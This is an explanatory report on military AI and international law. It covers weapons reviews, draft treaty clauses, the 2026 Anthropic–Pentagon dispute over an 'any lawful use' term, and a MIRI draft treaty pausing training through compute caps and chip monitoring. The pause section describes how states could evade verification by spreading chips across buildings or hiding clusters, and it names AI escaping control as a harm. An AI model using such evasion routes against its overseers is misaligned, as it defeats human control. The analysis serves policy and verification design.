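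Deciding when to repeat a review is harder if a system learns in the field or engineers alter it every few days. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much change makes a weapon new. The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. If the civilians returned to the nearly empty town, the share of correct flags would fall from 95% to one in six. Khachatryan therefore proposes recurring reviews, each signed by legal, technical and operational officials.

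### Preparing for war in peacetime

Lubin argues more broadly that international law barely regulates how states prepare for war. Lawyers have separate rules for starting a war and for fighting one, but much of what happens in a war depends on choices that engineers and officials made years earlier. Philosophers call the principles that should govern those choices *jus ante bellum*, or the just preparation for war, and Lubin wants lawyers to adopt the idea.

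He illustrates the problem with an invented drone fleet, Emberstrike. Its engineers train it in peacetime, mostly on data from fighting in open countryside, and the army sends it to a city. It misclassifies people repairing rooftop aerials as fighters and produces more alerts than its operators can assess, so commanders start approving strikes on incomplete information. The rule that a human must authorise each strike is still formally in force but no longer protects anyone.

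Lubin examines four kinds of preparation and finds a humanitarian rule for each, though all four rules are weak:

- **Arms development:** Article 36 applies, with the gaps in membership and practice already described.
- **Positioning forces in advance:** the duty to keep military sites away from civilians where possible also applies when states build them in peacetime. Lubin thinks lawyers could extend this duty to cyber weapons that a state hides in foreign networks, but nobody has tested that reading.
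- **Intelligence:** armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lubin believes this covers peacetime data collection for military operations, but he admits that this is a progressive reading of a 1977 text.
- **Training:** the Geneva Conventions expressly require states to teach humanitarian law in peacetime, but offer little guidance on how.

Other branches of international law do not fill the gap. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, but the rule is too undeveloped to govern most preparations. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, which excludes most peacetime conduct. International prosecutors have also rarely pursued companies.

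Lubin concedes that Emberstrike is deliberately exaggerated, and an army that used it in a city would plainly break existing law. But he points out that no outside body has the power to intervene while the engineers are choosing the wrong data, and by the time the law clearly applies, civilians may be dead.

A 1988 case suggests that it is right to look at the design stage. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Mitt Regan of Georgetown University attributes the disaster to poor interaction between the crew and a badly designed interface. The interface's faults were already known, but nobody had corrected them. A human made the final decision to fire, so a rule that required only human approval would not have prevented the attack.

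### What a new commitment would have to add

Any new commitment to humanitarian law on AI risks being redundant, because the law already binds the states that would make it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that humanitarian law applies at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. A treaty that only required its parties to obey the laws of war when they use AI would give them no new duties. It might help settle arguments about whether the law applies, but few governments dispute that it does.

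The US-led Political Declaration has more specific content but no legal force. Its original version listed twelve sets of best practices for developing, deploying and using military AI. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, these include rigorous testing, steps to avoid unintended consequences and reduce unintended bias, and use in line with states' existing legal obligations. The note explains that the American approach aims to make military AI safer and more lawful without prohibiting it. An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

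The declaration's practices on testing and bias would add something to existing law if they were binding, but a treaty that only committed states to obey existing law would add almost nothing. Draft articles on autonomous weapons that the United States and six other states proposed in May 2023 had the same weakness. They covered prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability, but their stated purpose was to clarify what existing law requires and to list measures for meeting it. The other states did not adopt them.

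A commitment could avoid redundancy by making vague rules specific, by letting outsiders check compliance, or by extending duties to companies and to peacetime. Clauses that did these things might read as follows:

1. *No party shall attack a person on the basis of an AI system's output alone. A named officer shall first confirm the target from evidence that the system did not use.*
2. *Before using an AI system to identify targets in an area, a party shall estimate how many of its identifications will be wrong there, and shall give that estimate to every officer who approves attacks.*
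3. *Each party shall keep a tamper-resistant record of the system's inputs and outputs and of every human approval. It shall open the record to an international panel within ninety days of a credible report of an unlawful attack.*
4. *Each party shall review an AI system before its armed forces use it to identify or attack targets, and again after any retraining, replacement or major change in the conditions of use. It shall send a summary of each review to the other parties.*
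5. *In peace and in war, each party shall require companies under its jurisdiction to disclose training data, test results and known faults to its reviewers before they supply an AI system for use in attacks.*

The requirement for independent evidence would stop an army from treating the 5,940 flags as a target list. A careful commander would already avoid this under the existing rule on precautions, but the clause would give a careless commander less room to argue that it was allowed. However, if software one day identified combatants more reliably than officers did, the clause would still force armies to use the slower and perhaps worse check. Anderson and Waxman's warning that a binding protocol would soon be out of date applies most strongly to rules this specific. The requirement to estimate the system's errors would probably stay useful for longer, because it doesn't specify a technology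 or an acceptable error rate.

Several of Khachatryan's proposals could go into the clauses on records and reviews. He wants tamper-resistant logs, named people responsible for each stage of a system's life, and testing by teams who try to make the system fail. He presents these mainly as tasks for states and their armed forces. Opening the logs to an international panel would be a much larger step, because targeting records reveal how an army gathers intelligence. But without it, the other parties would have to trust each government's account of its own conduct.

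A treaty binds states, so the clause on companies would require each state to impose the duty through its own legislation. The law would then apply at the design stage that worries Lubin, and reviewers could discover that Emberstrike's training data came from the wrong kind of terrain before any army used Emberstrike.

Even these clauses would apply only once somebody supplied or used AI for attacks. A clause that restricted the training of models regardless of their purpose would limit development and so make the commitment partly a pause.

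### "Any lawful use" against fixed restrictions

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fell out over a contract term that resembles a bare promise to obey the law. The government insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if they were lawful.

The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions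 but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept. The day before the deadline, its chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage national security systems. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

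Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. He did not claim that the law prohibits them. He argued that some of the surveillance he feared was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

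The government mainly objected that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. In an internal memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions apart from its usage policies. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military.

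American courts have so far disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she noted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still going on in November. Both rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers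 and leave open whether using Claude in an autonomous weapon would be lawful.

The dispute shows how little a promise of lawful use adds, because the department had to obey the law under either version of the contract. The "any lawful use" term also left the department's own lawyers to decide in the first instance what was lawful. In the invented example, the term would let an army use the autonomous drone over a remote base, and over the town too if its lawyers misjudged the error rate. Anthropic's restriction would rule out both uses, even though the one over the base might be lawful and valuable. But nobody would have to calculate the share of civilians to know that the town was off limits.

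A fixed restriction still has to define how much autonomy a weapon may have. Amodei supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and objected only to those that take humans out of the loop entirely, so it remains difficult to decide which degrees of autonomy to prohibit, as it has long been.

Anthropic's restrictions were also weak in practice. The court found that they existed only in the contract, although Efthimia Bechrakis, a lawyer, describes them in *Code of War* as design features. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a breach, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that building the ban on autonomous warfare into the model was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported.

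A company's policy can also change, and a customer can go elsewhere. Bechrakis notes that OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and replaced it with narrower limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The two sides could not agree on who had the right to set the limits, though the practical stakes may have been small at the time. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

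The dispute is an imperfect model for a treaty. "Lawful" in the contract covered American law as well as the laws of war, and a humanitarian-law treaty would do little about domestic mass surveillance in peacetime. Unlike Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, a treaty restriction would bind the state itself, whichever company supplied the model. Governments would have set the limit themselves, which would answer the complaint that a private company held a veto, but not Michael's complaint about constraints that go beyond existing law, because a commitment would need such constraints to add anything.

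## What would a pause on AI development require, and could it be checked?

A pause would restrict training itself, so governments that joined one would have to control what happens in their own data centres in peacetime and convince rival governments that they were doing so.

The most detailed plan for a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. Its members would prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers could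 build it safely. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the draft restricts the steps that might lead to one.

### The limits on training

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. A developer would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train freely below 10²² FLOP.

The cap is lower than the compute leading developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running those models. But anyone can download many of them, so the draft sets a stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. This includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty.

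To get approval for a training run, a developer would give the treaty's technical agency its code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature even for a run with 1% of DeepSeek-V3's compute. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency could demand copies of the model during training or order a halt. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, some of them above the cap.

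Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit before the MIRI draft did, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. His treaty would have banned more than the MIRI draft, requiring states to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, for both civilian and military purposes. But it left most of the checking for later. Each state would report its own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency. Miotti also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers mostly train at lower precision, so a government could have argued that most of a modern training run did not count. The MIRI draft closes that gap by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

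The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a looser cap. It would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. PauseAI wants individual countries to start now but does not expect them to hold back for long unless others do too.

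Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do rather than the compute that goes into it. They settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and the number of operations is fairly easy to define and measure.

### Why governments could watch the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies supply most of the fast memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

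Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of measurement, draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, as well as substations and power lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000.

Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, they would have to update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

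Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because companies would still be allowed to run existing models for customers. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting customers use existing models. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

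### How long a small cluster would need

A simple formula gives the compute that a cluster can deliver:

**FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which is commonly used to save time. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, sixteen H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the 10²⁴ cap in two years.

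| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When MIRI expects to register clusters this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Under the schedule, governments would find each size of cluster, from 10,000 chips down to 16, at about the time it could finish a prohibited run begun on the treaty's first day. The schedule also implies that the smallest covered clusters would miss the 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably 10,000 as well. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

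Two years is a long time to run a secret project for one model, which is why the limit is 16 H100s. But the limit is much less effective against further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s would reach the 10²³ FLOP cap on post-training in 73 days. A group could download a strong model and improve it beyond what the treaty allowed without ever owning enough chips to have to declare them.

A larger group could buy 1,008 H100s for about $32 million and spread them across 63 buildings, 16 to a building. If the sites worked together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, or in about four months if slow internet links wasted nine-tenths of their capacity. The draft outlaws this by treating chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it bans research into better methods of distributed training. But no single building would stand out in satellite images, so investigators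 would have to rely on sales records, informants and undercover operations.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Monitoring factories would not locate those, so the draft requires states to search for existing chips and count new ones.

### Secret projects and military sites

A government that wanted to cheat could sabotage the search in its own country, which Scher and colleagues call a significant challenge. They propose combining several sources of information, so that a secret project would have to escape all of them. The United States and China would each keep spying on the other and receive everything the agency learned. A data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report a secret project, and the draft offers informants and their families asylum. Any member could also request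 an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The weak point of these inspections is that the draft requires approval by consensus on an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would be a warning, but the other side still would not know what was in the building. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by having a fifteen-member council approve inspections by majority vote. The great powers might find that version harder to accept because none of them could block an inspection alone.

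The draft treaty covers armed forces, but it allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites, with more reliance on automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues defend this as a way to make the treaty acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, which may not want inspectors in their data centres at all. They concede that members might see different rules for different sites as unfair. The sites where inspectors have the least access would also be the best places to hide a prohibited training run. No outside group has tested the whole system of checks, so its reliability still rests on the proposers' judgement.

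### How better methods erode a cap

Even with perfect inspections, a fixed cap on compute would weaken as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose regulators set the cap at one-tenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the tenfold margin would last log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If the requirement fell by a factor of ten each year, the margin would last one year.

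The limit on unmonitored chips would also become less effective over time. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep the same control over what people could train in secret. They would then be monitoring equipment that consumers might own, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

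Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) suggests this could matter soon. It reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about fifty times less compute. The saving ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. The run cost about $500,000 and used about half the compute of GPT-3, a 2020 model, well below the 10²⁴ cap. Sixteen H100s could do a run of that size in about four months if the model fitted in their memory. The MIRI draft would still require approval for such a run, but a developer with an undeclared cluster would not seek it.

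Magic's figure compares two companies' methods, so it isn't an annual rate. Progress has been slower at a much smaller scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

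Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and many improvements help more as training grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A low cap on training compute might therefore lose its effect more slowly than results from the largest models imply, although Magic's gains came at a scale the MIRI draft would permit.

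The newest evidence on the pace of AI development is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model, after the first and usually largest stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. The chief scientist wants developers to base shared safety standards on this measure (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

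Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, which a cap would prevent, so we can't conclude that a compute cap now erodes seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied the delayed scaling and two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The data do not settle how fast a cap would erode today, so it would be risky for a treaty to assume a steady rate of threefold a year.

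### Limiting research, or capping a different measure

Because of this erosion, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. The agency would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any of the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. PauseAI likewise suggests limiting the publication of new training methods.

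These restrictions go much further than the 2023 open letter, which did not call for limits on research, and they would be harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI undetected. They accept these drawbacks because AI would keep becoming more capable through better methods if only compute were limited.

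AI systems may also do some of this research. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that once AI can automate a large part of AI development, a pause would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and this would require more intrusive checks. AI may reach that point soon. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

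Another response to erosion is to cap pretraining loss instead of compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a version that Pachocki suggested. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its AI reached a set milestone. A more efficient method would bring a company to this limit sooner, but would not weaken the limit the way it weakens a compute cap.

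A limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Companies held at a loss limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. The MIRI draft is stronger on this point because it counts reinforcement learning towards its compute caps. Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides up text, which makes companies hard to compare. Inspectors would need a standard test that every developer accepted.

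### States that refuse to join or break the rules

A pause that covered only its members would let everyone else catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The MIRI draft therefore withholds chips and chip-making equipment from states that don't join, while members could keep using theirs under supervision. Members could also monitor non-members for signs of dangerous work.

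If a member is suspected of a violation, the process starts with a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, the draft would allow a state to take "Protective Actions" against members and non-members, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The state would need credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or about to start, and the action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The state would publicly explain the action's purpose and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

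Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war that a treaty on AI should help to avoid. Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use force anyway, and that a clear threat makes the use of force less likely. They also argue that written conditions help prevent abuse. Their reply is weakest for states outside the treaty, which would not have agreed to treat an attack as anything but aggression. The safeguard against abuse is also weak for the states where it matters most, the United States and China. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so either state could block a finding against itself.

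The draft's legal basis is also contentious. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A strike on another state's data centre would itself start an armed conflict, so governments that enforced a pause by force would still be bound by humanitarian law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The draft sets a lower standard, requiring attackers to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

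### How a pause would end

Before agreeing to stop AI development, governments would want to know how it could restart. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its proposers expect a halt might last decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it, including a field of safety research with years of successes, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Miotti's treaty would let the future agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy systems above the cap safely. Neither draft provides a test that would settle whether its conditions had been met.

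The question has received little attention. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a compute cap that governments would raise in steps, and compares ways of deciding when to raise it. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final months preparing to rush ahead. A period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify. But someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident, and a good record under the cap would reveal little about models built after it was raised.

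Finke rates progress in safety research and preparation as the most accurate guide, but such progress is hard to turn into a rule. One possible rule would require that skilled testers fail to make a powerful model produce harmful output. The same system could pass or fail that test depending on how many people tried to break it. In a 2025 study that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

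Finke therefore recommends that governments pause first and settle the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states had not settled the conditions by the end of the five years, they could agree to extend the pause by two years or let it expire.

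That arrangement favours states that want to resume development, because any one of them could refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could raise the cap without the other's approval, which favours states that want the pause to continue. The same veto would make it harder to lower the cap as methods improved. The head of the agency could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

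A state might also want to leave early. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because a frontier data centre has been built in about that time and a member may need to respond if an outsider starts building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing state hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The state could also face Protective Actions after it leaves. If the state kept its chips running, notice would offer little protection, since a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap within three hours of the state's departure.

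## Which harms would each approach prevent?

The two approaches would mostly prevent different harms. The comparison is simplest if we assume that everyone obeys. With binding humanitarian-law commitments, every state and armed group would follow the existing rules in every attack. Under a pause, nobody would train a model above the cap from today onwards, but companies and armies would keep using the models they already have, as the MIRI draft allows.

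| Harm | Humanitarian law, fully obeyed | A pause on training, fully obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on wrongly identified targets | Prevents careless errors, but not reasonable mistakes | Almost no effect |
| Autonomous drones that kill civilians | Prevents unlawful launches, but allows some incidental deaths | Almost no effect |
| Autonomous drones that kill soldiers | Mostly permits it, unless states agree a new ban | Almost no effect |
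| Models under test that break into real systems | Does not apply | Keeps more capable models out of such tests |
| Criminal misuse | Does not apply, apart from some weapons treaties | Stops new models from giving criminals better tools |
| Domestic surveillance in peacetime | Does not apply | Little effect |
| Job loss | Does not apply | Slows it |
| Loss of control | Covers only military systems whose effects nobody can limit | Prevents it in more powerful systems while the pause lasts |
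| War between great powers | Limits how they fight, not whether they fight | May make war less likely |

### Target lists in Gaza

Besides Lavender and Gospel, Israel has used a targeting tool in Gaza called Where's Daddy, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. Most of what the public knows about how officers used these tools comes from anonymous sources.

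In the main account, published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, six intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff often spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten was marked wrongly. Where's Daddy reportedly alerted them when a marked man came home to his family. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

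If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. At twenty seconds a name, staff could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, but checking the target's sex would have caught very few of the errors.

An army that fully obeyed humanitarian law could not have worked this way. The law requires doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a combatant, and confirming that he is a man falls far short of that. Bombing him at home would also be hard to justify if planners could reach him somewhere else. But full compliance would not have spared every civilian, because the proportionality rule allows some incidental deaths. The officers said that in the war's first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. That looks excessive, though the rule sets no numerical limit.

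Full compliance would also mean slowing down. Khachatryan's warning about rushed commanders applies here. Laurent Gisel, who leads the ICRC's legal work on warfare, told Gault that people also trust automated systems more when they are tired or stressed, as soldiers usually are (*AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, 2026).

A pause on training would have done almost nothing to prevent the use of the targeting software Lavender in Gaza. +972 reported that Lavender scored people on data such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. Training a model of that kind probably takes far less compute than any proposed cap would allow. The halt on AI in targeting that Amnesty International and others want would have prohibited Lavender, because it restricts use rather than training.

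### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible.

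The school building once belonged to the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, given public entrances and painted blue and pink, but American intelligence records still listed it as a military site. The officers who prepared the strike reportedly relied on that listing without checking it against recent images. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted the changes years earlier, but nobody read the note because the military's systems did not share information.

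The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings and that the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

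AI played a large part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications, then suggested targets, weapons and the units best placed to strike. The system had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

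Maven's part in the Minab error is less certain. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and the people quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human reviewers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

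These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, the software may have passed the error on, and people approved the strike. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or launched it.

Full compliance with humanitarian law would almost certainly have saved the school. Just Security argues that relying on data many years out of date does not meet the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, especially a fixed building whose new use was visible in public satellite images. Lack of time was not a good excuse either. Checking each of the 13,000 targets for thirty minutes would have taken 6,500 hours, which about 21 officers could have covered in eight-hour shifts throughout the 38 days. Officers could also have checked a fixed building before the war began.

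Binding humanitarian-law commitments may leave a gap, because the United States holds that an attack is lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believes the target is military. On that view, an army could destroy a school and still comply, if the mistake was reasonable. The public evidence makes it hard to call the US strike on the Minab school in Iran a reasonable mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that it is hard to deny the planners at least accepted the risk of an unlawful attack.

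A pause starting today would leave Maven in use. Even a permanent pause beginning with the 2023 open letter would probably not have saved the school, since Maven dates from 2017 and the false label was a database entry. Militaries made the same kind of error before they had such software. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because its planners relied on an outdated map. Software that connected the analyst's note to the target list might have prevented the Minab strike, which is consistent with the argument for more precise weapons. That software would not have required a more powerful general model.

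### Drones in Ukraine

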